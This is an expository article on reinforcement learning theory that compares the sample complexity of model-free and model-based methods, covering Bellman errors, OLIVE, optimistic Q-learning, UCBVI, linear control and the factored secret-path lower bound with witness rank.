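# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning: what model-free guarantees can and cannot achieve with general function approximation

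## Learning values, policies or a model: the problem and its vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. It starts without a description of its environment. A model-based learner uses its experience to estimate how the environment behaves, then plans as though the estimate were true. A model-free learner uses its experience to fit the long-run value of each action, or a rule for choosing actions, without estimating how the environment behaves.

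*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes two plausible but opposing intuitions about whether model-based or model-free learning needs less experience. One is that a model-based learner should learn faster because it learns from every transition it observes. The other is that it may need more data, because a model has more parameters to get right and the learner may waste data on parts of the environment that don't affect reward.

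### The decision problem

The usual setting is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), in which each episode lasts H steps and H is called the horizon. At step h the learner observes a state sₕ, takes an action aₕ, receives a reward rₕ and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the step, the current state and the action. The model consists of these transition probabilities and the rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Much of the theory scales rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1.

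In one example, an episode starts in state s and lasts two steps, each with two actions, left and right. At the first step, left gives no reward and leads to state x or state y with probability 1/2 each, while right gives a reward of 0.1 and always leads to y. At the second step, left gives a reward of 0.6 in x and 0 in y, and right gives 0 in x and 0.2 in y.

The optimal value function Q* gives, for each state and action, the expected future reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. One computes it backwards from the last step, where it equals the reward, so the best value is 0.6 in x and 0.2 in y. At the first step, Q*(s, left) = 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and Q*(s, right) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The best policy goes left, then left again in x or right in y, and earns 0.4 on average.

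The backward step has a name, the Bellman update, after Richard Bellman. It turns any guess f about next-step values into a guess about this step:

(Tf)(s, a) = expected reward of a in s + expected value of max f(s′, a′) over next actions a′

Q* is the only function that satisfies Q* = TQ* at every step. For any other guess f, the Bellman error is f − Tf. Suppose f agrees with Q* except that f(y, left) = 0.7 and f(s, right) = 0.9. Then (Tf)(s, right) = 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so the Bellman error at (s, right) is 0.1. At (y, left), the true reward is 0 and the error is 0.7.

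The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability that it visits each state-action pair at a given step. The best policy above has occupancy 1/2 on (x, left) and 1/2 on (y, right) at the second step. A policy's value is the sum of each occupancy times the corresponding reward, here 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Most of the difficulty in what follows arises because a learner only gets data on the state-action pairs its own policy visits, and other policies can have very different occupancies.

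### Why the learner needs a class of functions

With only a few states, a learner can keep a separate estimate for each one, but the number of episodes it needs grows with the number of states S. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the best possible learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode. If the state is a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰. The learner will never see most of them and may never see any twice.

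The learner has to apply what it learns in one state to others, so the designer fixes in advance a class of candidates from which it chooses. A value class F contains candidate value functions, such as all neural networks of one fixed architecture, and a model class M contains candidate environments. The basic assumption is realizability, which means that the class contains the true object, Q* for F and the true environment for M. Sun and colleagues note that theorists cannot drop this assumption altogether, because competing with the best member of an arbitrary class can take exponentially many episodes.

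A realizable model class always yields a realizable value class. A planner can compute the optimal value function Q_M of any candidate environment M without using any data. If the true environment is among the candidates, Q* is among the computed functions. Each model produces one function, so the value class is never larger than the model class.

Q* does not determine the model. Suppose that in the example left paid 0.1 in state s and reached x only one time in four. Its value would still be 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so every entry of Q* would stay the same, but the best policy would visit x half as often. Any reward r between 0 and 0.2 gives the same Q* if left reaches x with probability 0.5 − 2.5r. A designer who knows only that F contains Q* can still define a realizable model class, the set of all environments whose optimal value function lies in F. *Model-Free Reinforcement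 Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) defines this class in passing. It is usually far too large to search model by model. Model realizability is therefore the stronger assumption. It requires the designer's model class to include a correct description of how the whole next observation is generated, while value realizability only requires F to contain Q*.

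### Counting episodes

Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best policy's. Regret measures the loss during learning by summing, over T episodes, the difference between the best policy's expected reward and that of the policy the learner played.

A regret bound usually implies a bound on sample complexity. If regret is at most √(CT) for some constant C, then a policy chosen at random from the T policies played loses at most √(C/T) on average, which falls to ε after C/ε² episodes. Similarly, regret of order T^(3/4) gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε⁴. Converting in the other direction gives a weaker regret bound. A learner that explores for C/ε² episodes and then repeats a policy that loses ε per episode has regret of about C/ε² + εT, which is of order T^(2/3)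 for the best choice of ε.

Both kinds of bound usually contain log|F| or log|M|, the logarithm of the number of candidates. The reason is elementary. Suppose the learner estimates some quantity between 0 and 1 for each candidate by averaging N independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one such average misses its target by more than ε to 2·exp(−2Nε²). With |F| candidates, the chance that any of them misses is at most |F| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ gives

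N = log(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²)

which is a rearrangement of a bound in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a million candidates require 876 samples and a million million require 1,566. Squaring the size of the class does not even double the cost. For infinite classes a covering number replaces |F|: the number of functions needed to come close to every member, as Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, set out.

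The calculation assumes that the same N samples are informative about every candidate. This holds in ordinary supervised learning, where the data come from one fixed distribution, but it can fail in reinforcement learning. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the standard counterexample, which resembles a combination lock. In a tree with H steps and K actions at each step, every sequence of actions leads to its own leaf, and one leaf gives a higher reward than the rest. A class with one candidate per sequence contains the truth, and its logarithm is only about H log K. But trying one sequence reveals almost nothing about the others, so the learner may have to try exponentially many sequences to find the best one.

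A realizable model class does not help here either. Sun and colleagues construct a family of MDPs with K^(H−1) candidate models and prove that any learner limited to a constant times K^(H−1)/ε² episodes fails on some member of the family with probability at least 1/3. With K = 2 actions and H = 50 steps, log|M| is only about 34, but the K^(H−1) factor in the episode bound is 2⁴⁹, which is more than 500 trillion.

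This is why the field mainly distinguishes polynomial from exponential growth. Jiang and colleagues call a learner sample-efficient if the number of episodes is polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions and a measure of the problem's structure, and polylogarithmic in the number of candidates. A polynomial bound can still be too large to be useful in practice. It also counts episodes rather than computing time, which for some of these algorithms grows with |F| itself rather than with its logarithm. Still, better analysis can often reduce a polynomial bound, but it cannot help a learner that actually needs K^H episodes.

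### Three definitions of "model-free"

Proving that model-free methods must fail in some settings requires a precise definition of "model-free". "Does not estimate the environment" is too vague, but the literature contains three precise definitions.

The oldest definition concerns memory. Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm model-free if its memory use is always o(S²A), that is, vanishingly small compared with S²A as the problem grows. With S states and A actions, a table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, one for each state, action and next state, while a table of values has SA. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the first table has ten million entries and the second has ten thousand. Strehl and Li describe the definition as "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive", and Chen and colleagues still use it in 2026. Because the limit applies at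 all times, a learner that keeps a complete log of its transitions will eventually exceed it, even if it uses the log only to fit values. The definition also assumes that one can count the states, so it offers little guidance where function classes matter most.

Sun and colleagues instead define "model-free" by the information an algorithm can access. Let G be a class of functions of states and actions. The G-profile of a state lists the values that every function in G assigns to it for each action. An algorithm is model-free using G if it accesses states only through their G-profiles. Suppose G contains Q* and the wrong guess f from the example. The profile of y is then (0, 0.2) from Q* and (0.7, 0.2) from f, while the profile of x is (0.6, 0) from both, so the learner can distinguish x from y. But if the environment had a third state z to which both functions assigned the values 0.6 and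 0, the learner could not distinguish z from x, even if their rewards and transitions differed. Under this definition, a model-free learner may be unable to distinguish some states, and a lower-bound proof can use this limitation.

The most recent definition concerns only the guarantee. Foster and colleagues, and Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025) in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, call a method model-free if its regret bound depends on the size of the value class and not on log|M|. Liu and colleagues explicitly allow the learner access to the model class. The learner sorts the models into groups that share one optimal value function and estimates only which group is correct. All the variants of the example with different r would fall into a single group, and the learner would use no data to tell them apart.

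These definitions can classify one algorithm in opposite ways. UCB-VI, a method for small state spaces, counts transitions, builds the full table of estimated probabilities and plans in it, with bonuses for rarely tried actions. It is model-based by the memory definition but model-free by the G-profile definition. In a small state space G normally contains every function, including, for each state, the function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the profile reveals the state and, as Sun and colleagues point out, the definition excludes no algorithm. The regret criterion also counts UCB-VI as model-free, at least for large T. Jin and colleagues give the best regret for this setting as √(H²SAT), which both model-based and model-free algorithms reach. That bound contains SA, whereas a bound that depended on the logarithm of the number of possible transition tables would contain S²A.

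An algorithm can also be model-free by one definition but not by others. The algorithm of Foster and colleagues chooses each policy by optimising over the entire list of candidate environments. It is model-free by their criterion, because its regret bound for value-based learning contains only the logarithm of the size of the value class, but it would be odd to call it model-free based on its memory use or the information it can access. A theorem that "model-free methods fail" therefore applies only to the definition it uses. Sun and colleagues concede that it can also depend on the choice of G, since a somewhat richer class may reveal the state, in which case their exponential lower bound no longer holds.

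### Play the most promising hypothesis that survives

Many model-free and model-based algorithms with guarantees follow the same scheme. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is consistent with the data so far. It picks the one that predicts the highest reward, plays the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis, and compares the outcome with the prediction. If they match, it stops. If not, it discards the hypothesis, along with all others that fail the same test. Picking the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward is called optimism, and discarding those that fail the test is called elimination.

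OLIVE, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, applies the scheme to value functions. Write π_f for the policy that takes the action with the highest f-value in each state, V_f for the reward that f predicts at the start of an episode, and V(π_f) for the reward that π_f really earns. The excess V_f − V(π_f) is the amount by which f overpromises. It obeys an exact identity:

V_f − V(π_f) = Σₕ E[ f(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ]

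where the sum runs over the H steps and the expectation over episodes that π_f itself generates. Each term is the average Bellman error of f at step h. The proof takes one line. Adding up the terms, every f(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) cancels against the same quantity at the next step. After the last step f is zero by convention, so what remains is the first prediction minus the sum of the rewards.

In the example, the wrong guess f recommends right in s and left in y. It predicts 0.9, and its policy earns 0.1. The Bellman errors on that path are 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to the missing 0.8. (The guess also has an error of −0.25 at (s, left), since f gives 0.4 there and its Bellman update gives 0.65. This does not enter the sum, because π_f never goes there.)

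An optimistic learner follows the remaining hypothesis that predicts the highest value. Q* has no Bellman error anywhere, so only sampling noise could make the learner discard it. While Q* remains, the highest prediction is at least what the best policy earns, so the learner's loss in that round is at most the overpromise. If the overpromise is at most ε, the policy is within ε of the best and the learner can stop. Otherwise at least one of the H steps has an average Bellman error above ε/H, and the learner can use data from that step to discard the hypothesis.

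Elimination without optimism is not enough. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives reward 0 and the other always gives reward 1. A function that predicts 0 for both, and breaks the tie in favor of the first action, passes every test on the policies of the class because its prediction for the action it selects is correct. An optimistic learner does not choose this function, because Q* predicts a higher reward.

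To test all the surviving candidates on one batch of episodes, OLIVE takes a uniformly random action at the step in question and evaluates each candidate using only the episodes in which that action matches the candidate's choice. This multiplies the data needed by K, but the amount then depends on the number of candidates only through log|F|. OLIVE tests the average Bellman error. Many later algorithms test the squared error instead, which is a sharper criterion but normally requires Bellman completeness, the assumption that the class contains the Bellman update of each of its functions.

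Sun and colleagues apply the same scheme to models. The learner plans in each surviving candidate environment, plays the policy of the one with the highest optimal value, and discards candidates whose simulated rewards and next states differ too much from those it observed. The identity still holds because each candidate environment has an optimal value function Q_M whose Bellman errors the learner can measure in the real environment. The test is stricter because a model can predict the average value correctly but the next states incorrectly.

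The argument so far does not limit the number of rounds. In the tree with one good leaf, each hypothesis predicts a high reward on its own path, and a failed attempt refutes only that hypothesis, so the scheme works through the K^(H−1) candidates one at a time. For a polynomial guarantee, the environment must have structure that makes each refutation evidence against many hypotheses at once. One such condition is that the matrix of Bellman errors has low rank, where each row is a data-collecting policy and each column is a hypothesis. Another is coverability, the existence of a single data distribution that covers the occupancy of every policy up to a moderate factor.

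## Small state tables and linear control

When the state space is small, learning doesn't require the environment to have special structure. A table of S states and A actions has only SA entries at each step, and every visit to an entry improves the learner's estimate of it. Model-based and model-free learners both succeed after polynomially many episodes, so the numbers of episodes they need can differ only by a polynomial factor. The same is true of linear control, the best-studied problem with continuous states.

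Papers on tabular reinforcement learning measure regret against the number of steps, T = KH, instead of the number of episodes, K. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a policy's value can be as large as H. Rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

### Q-learning with an exploration bonus

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of value estimates and updates one entry after each transition. It usually explores by the ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random action otherwise. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, recall a tiny environment in which this rule fails. During the first half of each episode, one action keeps the learner in a special state, and any other action removes it for the rest of the episode. The learner can earn a reward only if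 it is still in that state in the second half. If all entries start at zero, none of them changes until the learner happens to pick the right action H/2 times in a row, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With A actions, the probability of this is at most A^(−H/2) per episode. With two actions and 50 steps, it takes about 34 million episodes on average, although the example needs only two states and a table of 200 entries.

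The fault lies in the exploration rule. Jin and colleagues keep Q-learning and replace the rule with optimism:

1. Set every entry Qₕ(s, a) to H, the highest possible value.
2. At step h, take the action with the highest entry in the current state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Let t be the number of times the learner has now taken this action in this state at this step. Replace Qₕ(s, a) with (1 − αₜ)Qₕ(s, a) + αₜ[r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₜ], where αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) is the learning rate and bₜ = c√(H³ι/t) is a bonus.
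4. Set Vₕ(s) to the highest entry in s, or to H if the entry exceeds H.

Here c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The bonus shrinks like 1/√t, as a confidence interval does, but is large enough to keep every entry above Q* with high probability. Rarely tried actions therefore look attractive to the learner.

The learning rate matters as much as the bonus. An ordinary average, with rate 1/t, would weight all t visits equally, including early ones made when the next-step values were still close to their starting value of H. The rate above puts most of the weight on roughly the last 1/H of the visits, which is the last hundred of 1,000 visits when H = 10. A rate of 1/√t would discount older visits too quickly and leave the estimate noisy. In the proof, the rate above ensures that errors are multiplied by only 1 + 1/H when they pass from one step to the previous one. Over H steps the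 factor is (1 + 1/H)^H, which is always below 2.72, whereas a factor of 2 per step would grow to 2^H.

The rest of the proof adds up the bonuses. As with OLIVE, optimism limits the loss in an episode to the amount by which the entries overestimate the return, and unrolling that amount over the steps leaves mainly a sum of bonuses. Apart from a factor of √(H³), the bonuses for an entry with n visits add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. At each step the K visits are spread over SA entries, and the sum is largest when they are spread evenly, which gives 2√(SAK). Multiplying by √(H³) and by H for the number of steps gives a regret of order √(H⁴SAT).

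A second version of the algorithm bases the bonus on the observed variance of the next-step values. Each value can vary by as much as H, but the variances over an episode add up to about H² instead of H³, which reduces the regret by a factor of √H to √(H³SAT).

### Comparison with planning in an estimated model

The model-based benchmark is UCBVI (written UCB-VI above), from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017). It estimates a table of transition probabilities and plans with them, adding exploration bonuses.

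A transition table has S²A unknowns per step, but a model-based algorithm doesn't need to estimate each one accurately. The older algorithm UCRL2 builds confidence sets around the transition probabilities themselves, so its regret bound includes the S² factor and is no better than √(H⁴S²AT). Azar, Osband and Munos instead bound the error in one number per state and action, the average value of the next state. That error depends on the range of the values and the number of samples, not on the number of possible next states. Their regret is √(HSAT) when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. When the probabilities differ between steps, there are H tables to learn instead of one, and the bound becomes √(H²SAT). Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have smaller regret in this second case, up to constants.

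| Algorithm | Regret over T steps | Episodes to come within ε | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (model-based) | √(H²SAT) | H³SA/ε² | S²AH |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | √(H⁴SAT) | H⁵SA/ε² | SAH |
| Q-learning, variance-based bonus | √(H³SAT) | H⁴SA/ε² | SAH |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(H²SAT) | H³SA/ε² | |

All entries omit logarithmic factors. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) gives the episode counts for Q-learning. Jin and colleagues call the same figures "samples", but each sample is an episode of H steps.

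The regret bounds for both approaches depend on S and A in the same way. The bound for the better version of Q-learning is larger than the model-based one by a factor of √H, so it requires H times as many episodes for the same guarantee, or 20 times as many when an episode has 20 steps. This gap is between two proved upper bounds, and later model-free algorithms closed it by reaching √(H²SAT).

These rates hold only once T is large. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the √(HSAT) bound for UCBVI requires T to be at least H³S³A, or 4 billion steps. The better Q-learning bound has an extra term of order √(H⁹S³A³), which exceeds the main term until T reaches about H⁶S²A², or 160 billion steps. With very many states, UCBVI has the higher threshold, because its threshold grows as S³ and that of Q-learning grows as S². Jin and colleagues did not know whether their extra term was an artefact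 of the proof. According to Chen and colleagues, model-based algorithms now attain the optimal rate even when data are very scarce.

The lasting advantage of Q-learning is its low memory use. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a full transition table takes 160 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, while the value table takes only 16 megabytes. Q-learning also does a small, fixed amount of work per step, while the running time of UCBVI grows as TS²A.

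Memory is also the only usual basis for defining "model-free" under which the comparison with model-based learning is very meaningful in the tabular setting. The G-profile definition excludes no tabular algorithm, because the full class of functions reveals the state. UCBVI therefore counts as model-free under that definition, so no lower bound against model-free learners defined this way can exceed what UCBVI achieves.

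### Access to a generator of samples

A generator, or simulator, returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner no longer has to explore, so the remaining question is how efficiently each approach uses its data. Most results are for discounted problems, which never end and in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), which plays the role of H and equals 100 when γ = 0.99.

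The model-based recipe is to draw N next states for every state-action pair, treat the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities and plan. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the best in every state once the total number of samples reaches about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate, and the guarantee covers every meaningful accuracy, from very small ε up to 1/(1 − γ).

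The estimated model can be very poor at that point. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a tenth of the range of values, N is about 10,000. If there are a million states, at least 99% of the entries in each row of the estimated table are zero. Planning still works because it needs correct averages of one value function, not correct probabilities. The proof is difficult because the planner computes this value function from the same samples, so the usual inequalities for independent data do not apply. An early analysis needed at least S²A/(1 − γ)² samples to get around this.

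The modern proofs use leave-one-out analysis. For each state s, one alters the estimated environment so that s leads only to itself, with a reward that leaves the value of s almost unchanged. The value function of the altered environment does not depend on the samples drawn at s, so the concentration inequalities apply to it, and it is nearly equal to the original value function.

Plain Q-learning with a generator draws one next state for every pair in each round and updates the whole table. Chen and colleagues prove that it needs about

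SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, now for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), where earlier work had covered only ε up to 1. The extra factor is real. On an example with four states and two actions, Q-learning that starts from zero and uses standard learning rates needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds to bring its root-mean-square error down to ε. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 100. At ε = 1 the model-based method needs about a million samples per pair and Q-learning about 100 million. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that makes 10 billion samples against a trillion, before constants and logarithms.

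The usual explanation is that Q-learning overestimates values. It updates each entry towards the maximum of several noisy entries, which is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same kind of update reaches the (1 − γ)³ rate.

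Rough arithmetic reproduces both rates. In a hard problem with γ = 0.99, the value of the next state has a standard deviation of about 10. A model-based learner averages all N samples of a state-action pair, so its error is 10/√N per step. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, this accumulates to 1,000/√N, which falls to 1 when N is one million.

Q-learning cannot average over all its rounds, because the error from its starting values must shrink. With learning rate η, that error shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(1 − γ) per round, so η must be at least about 1/((1 − γ)N). A running average at that rate reflects roughly the last (1 − γ)N rounds, or 1% of the data, so the noise in each entry is 100/√N. This noise would largely cancel over the rounds without the maximum, but the maximum turns it into an upward bias that accumulates over the 100 steps to 10,000/√N. The bias falls to 1 only at 100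 million samples.

Variance reduction removes most of that noise. The learner fixes a reference table Q̄ and estimates its Bellman update once, from a large batch of samples. In the following rounds it uses each new sample s′ only to estimate a correction, the difference between the highest entries of the current table and Q̄ at s′. The two tables are close, so the correction and its noise are small. After some rounds the current table becomes the new reference and the cycle repeats. The main remaining error comes from the large-batch estimate, which averages over all its samples as the model-based method does. The learner stores only a few tables of size SA.

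Sidford and colleagues in 2018 and Wainwright in 2019 obtained the (1 − γ)³ rate in this way for small ε, but their guarantees hold only above a threshold sample size. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any model-free method can be optimal in every regime while keeping its memory advantage.

The generator results also show how little exploration costs in a table. For episodes of H steps, the model-based method needs H³/ε² samples for each combination of state, action and step, or SAH⁴/ε² in total. UCBVI, which has to find its own way to each state, needs H³SA/ε² episodes of H steps, which is the same number. (The generator buys a somewhat stronger guarantee, since it covers every state and not only the starting one.)

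### Linear control

In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem, the state x is a vector of n numbers and the control input u is a vector of d numbers. The next state is Ax + Bu plus Gaussian noise, where A and B are fixed matrices unknown to the learner, and the cost is a quadratic function of x and u. A model has n(n + d) numbers and a Q-function has about (n + d)², so the memory definition does not distinguish model-free from model-based methods here.

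Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, first compared two ways of evaluating a given controller from one long run of T steps. The value of a state x is a quadratic form in x, so both methods estimate an n × n matrix P. The plug-in method uses least squares to estimate the matrix that maps each state to the expected next state, then solves an equation for P. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) chooses P without estimating the dynamics, so that the value of each state agrees as well as possible with the observed cost plus the value of the next state.

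On a simple family of systems, the squared error of the plug-in method is of order n²/T and that of LSTD is at least of order n³/T, for large T. With 20 state variables, LSTD needs a run about 20 times as long to reach the same error, up to constants. This gap exists even though Tu and Recht gave LSTD the true average cost, which it would normally have to estimate. Both methods fit on the order of n² unknowns, but LSTD's regression is noisier. Each plug-in regression predicts one coordinate of the next state, while LSTD is affected by the randomness in the next state's whole value, whose variance grows with n. A further theorem shows that no estimator can beat n²/T on such systems by more than a constant factor.

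The second comparison concerned finding a good controller from K episodes of H steps. The systems were ones in which the best controller cancels the predictable part of the next state, so that policy gradient is sure to converge to it. The model-based method applies random inputs, fits A and B and computes the best controller for the fitted system. Its excess cost is of order nd/K, which is again the best possible on this family. Policy gradient adjusts the controller directly, using a noisy estimate of how the cost changes. Its result depends on the baseline, a quantity subtracted from the observed costs to reduce noise:

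- with effectively no baseline, the excess cost is at least of order H²dn³/K;
- with the exact value function as baseline, Hdn²/K;
- with the exact advantage function (how much better an input is than the controller's average), d²n/K.

For n = 20, d = 5 and H = 10, these are 40,000, 200 and 5 times the model-based figure, again up to constants. The last two are optimistic for policy gradient, which in practice has to estimate its baseline.

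These lower bounds apply to LSTD and to one version of policy gradient with a particular step size, as the amount of data goes to infinity. They do not rule out a better model-free algorithm. One was found for small state tables, where plain Q-learning provably loses a factor of 1/(1 − γ) but adding variance reduction recovers it for small ε. Tu and Recht left to future work a lower bound for all model-free methods, as Sun and colleagues define them.

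If G were the class of all quadratic functions of state and input, a learner that is model-free under that definition could still run the plug-in method. G would contain the product of each state coordinate and an input coordinate, which equals the state coordinate when the input coordinate is 1, so the profile would reveal the state, as it does in a table. Proving a gap against every model-free learner requires a class G that contains Q* but whose profile does not reveal the full state, as in the factored environments where Sun and colleagues prove an exponential gap.

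## Factored environments: an exponential gap in favour of models

In many environments the state is a list of variables, and only a few of them influence any one variable's next value. Tomorrow's stock of a product in a warehouse depends on today's stock of that product and on the manager's order, and hardly at all on the other products. A factored MDP makes this idea exact. The state x has d coordinates, each with a value from a small set O. Each coordinate i has a fixed set of parents, which are the coordinates that directly influence it, and the transition probability is a product over coordinates:

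P(x′ | x, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(x′[i] | x[parents of i], a)

The factors may also differ from step to step. With 20 coordinates, four values each and one parent each, there are 4²⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. With two actions and 22 steps, the transition model has only 20 × 22 × 2 × 16 = 14,080 parameters, a count denoted L in the literature. Theorists usually assume that the learner knows the parents and the reward function, so it only has to estimate these L parameters. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives two model-based algorithms whose regret grows polynomially with the number of parameters.

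Even when the transitions factor, the optimal value function Q* generally does not, so it does not inherit this compactness. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this gap in representation size, whereas the result of Sun and colleagues concerns the number of episodes.

### The secret path

Sun and colleagues built a family of factored MDPs in which each of the d coordinates takes a value in {−1, 0, 1, 2} and an episode lasts H = d + 2 steps. The start state is all zeros and the actions are −1 and +1. At step h the environment writes the learner's action into coordinate h and leaves the others alone, so after d steps the state is a list of the learner's actions. The last transition, where only one action is available, compares this list with a secret path of d actions. Coordinates that match the path keep their values, and the rest become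 2. The reward is 1 if the final state contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

Each coordinate's only parent is itself, so the environment is factored. Each of the 2ᵈ paths has its own environment, and these environments differ only in the last transition.

When d = 4 and the secret path is (+1, −1, −1, +1), a learner that plays +1 four times ends in the state (1, 2, 2, 1) and earns nothing. The 2s mark exactly the actions it got wrong, so the learner flips those two and earns the reward in the next episode. With d = 20, one failed episode likewise identifies the secret path among 1,048,576 candidates, whatever actions the learner tried.

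Suppose the learner is model-free under the G-profile definition, so it sees only the values that the functions in G give to a state. Let G contain the optimal value functions of all 2²⁰ environments, the smallest class certain to contain Q*. At the last step a state's value is its reward, and all the environments share one reward function. Every function in G therefore gives 0 to every state that contains a 2, so the learner cannot tell the 1,048,575 possible failures apart.

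The earlier states don't help either. In those states, the function for a candidate path gives an action the value 1 if adding it to the learner's actions so far forms the beginning of that path, and 0 otherwise. These values depend on the learner's actions, not on the secret. The learner only finds out whether each episode succeeded, and trying the paths one by one takes about 524,000 episodes on average.

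### Why no cleverer model-free learner can do better

The proof also has to rule out all strategies other than trying paths one by one. Sun and colleagues do this with a second family that differs only in the last transition. In that transition, the state stays as it is if the list of actions equals the secret path, and otherwise every coordinate becomes 2. This family is not factored, because the next value of each coordinate depends on all of them.

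In the second family, even a learner that reads the coordinates finds out only whether it succeeded. The problem is again the tree with one good leaf, which is in effect a bandit (a one-step choice among options with unknown rewards) with 2ᵈ options, so any algorithm needs on the order of 2ᵈ tries.

For the same secret path and the same actions, the two families produce identical rewards and identical G-profiles at every step. A learner that sees only profiles therefore behaves identically in both, so the lower bound also holds for the factored family. For any algorithm that is model-free using G and plays o(2ᴴ) episodes, there is some member of the family on which it returns a policy more than 1/2 worse than the best, with probability at least 1/3. Adding the optimal policies to G doesn't change this result, because one can compute them from the value functions in G. The bound therefore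 covers policy search as well as value-based algorithms such as OLIVE.

Bellman completeness by itself does not remove the lower bound for model-free learners. The bound holds for the secret-path family even though its function class is complete. The class is complete because the Bellman update of the shared reward function is the true Q* one step earlier, and at all earlier steps the update of each candidate function is that same candidate.

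Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the reason with a simpler theorem about deterministic environments with a fixed reward function. Given some observed transitions, one can keep every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on them, or keep every candidate model that agrees with them and compute those models' value functions. The second method never keeps more value functions than the first and sometimes keeps fewer. Both methods keep the same value functions if the model class contains every possible transition table. In the secret-path family with d = 20, one failed episode leaves 1,048,575 value functions that satisfy the Bellman equation but only one model that agrees with the observed transitions.

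### Test functions and the witness rank

A learner in the secret-path game can spot the 2s directly, but a general algorithm needs a systematic way to detect wrong models. Sun and colleagues use test functions, each of which takes a transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and returns a number. For a test function f, the learner compares the average of f over observed transitions with the average that a candidate model predicts from the same states and actions. The largest difference over a class 𝓕 of test functions is the model's witnessed misfit.

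The choice of 𝓕 determines how strict the test is. If the only test function for a model is the reward plus that model's value of the next state, the misfit is the average Bellman error, which OLIVE measures. If 𝓕 contains every function with values between −1 and 1, any difference between the predicted and the true distribution adds to the misfit. After a failed episode in the secret-path family, the Bellman error rules out only the model whose path the learner just followed. A test function that checks whether coordinate 3 has become 2 rules out half the models at once, and 20 such functions rule out all but the true one.

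The algorithm uses these tests in the same optimistic scheme as OLIVE. If the return of the chosen model's policy is within ε/2 of the model's prediction, the learner stops and returns that policy. Otherwise, it finds a step where the model's estimated average Bellman error is at least ε/(4H) and plays the policy for another batch of episodes, taking a uniformly random action at that step. It then discards every remaining model whose misfit on this batch exceeds a threshold.

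The guarantee requires 𝓕 to be rich enough that a misfit is always at least as large as the corresponding Bellman error. A model that predicted too high a value then always fails the test, usually along with many other models.

The number of other policies needed depends on the witness rank. Roughly, this is the rank W of a matrix with a row for each model whose policy collects the data, a column for each model under test, and the misfit as the entry. W well-chosen policies are enough to detect every wrong model, because the rows for all other policies are linear combinations of theirs. The formal definition allows a lower value, the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries lie between κ times the Bellman error and the misfit, for some κ between 0 and 1.

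To bound the number of rounds, write each entry as an inner product of two W-dimensional vectors, one for the data-collecting policy and one for the model under test. The vectors of the surviving models lie inside an ellipsoid. A round that doesn't end the algorithm finds a direction in which some survivor lies far out, and discards everything far out in that direction. The smallest ellipsoid around what remains has at most 3/5 of the old volume. It can never shrink below a certain small ball, since the test doesn't discard models that close to the centre, so there are at most about HW rounds, up to a logarithm. Each round takes on the order of H²KW·log(|M||𝓕|)/(κε)² episodes, where K is the number of actions, and the total is of order

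H³W²K · log(|M||𝓕|/δ) / (κ²ε²)

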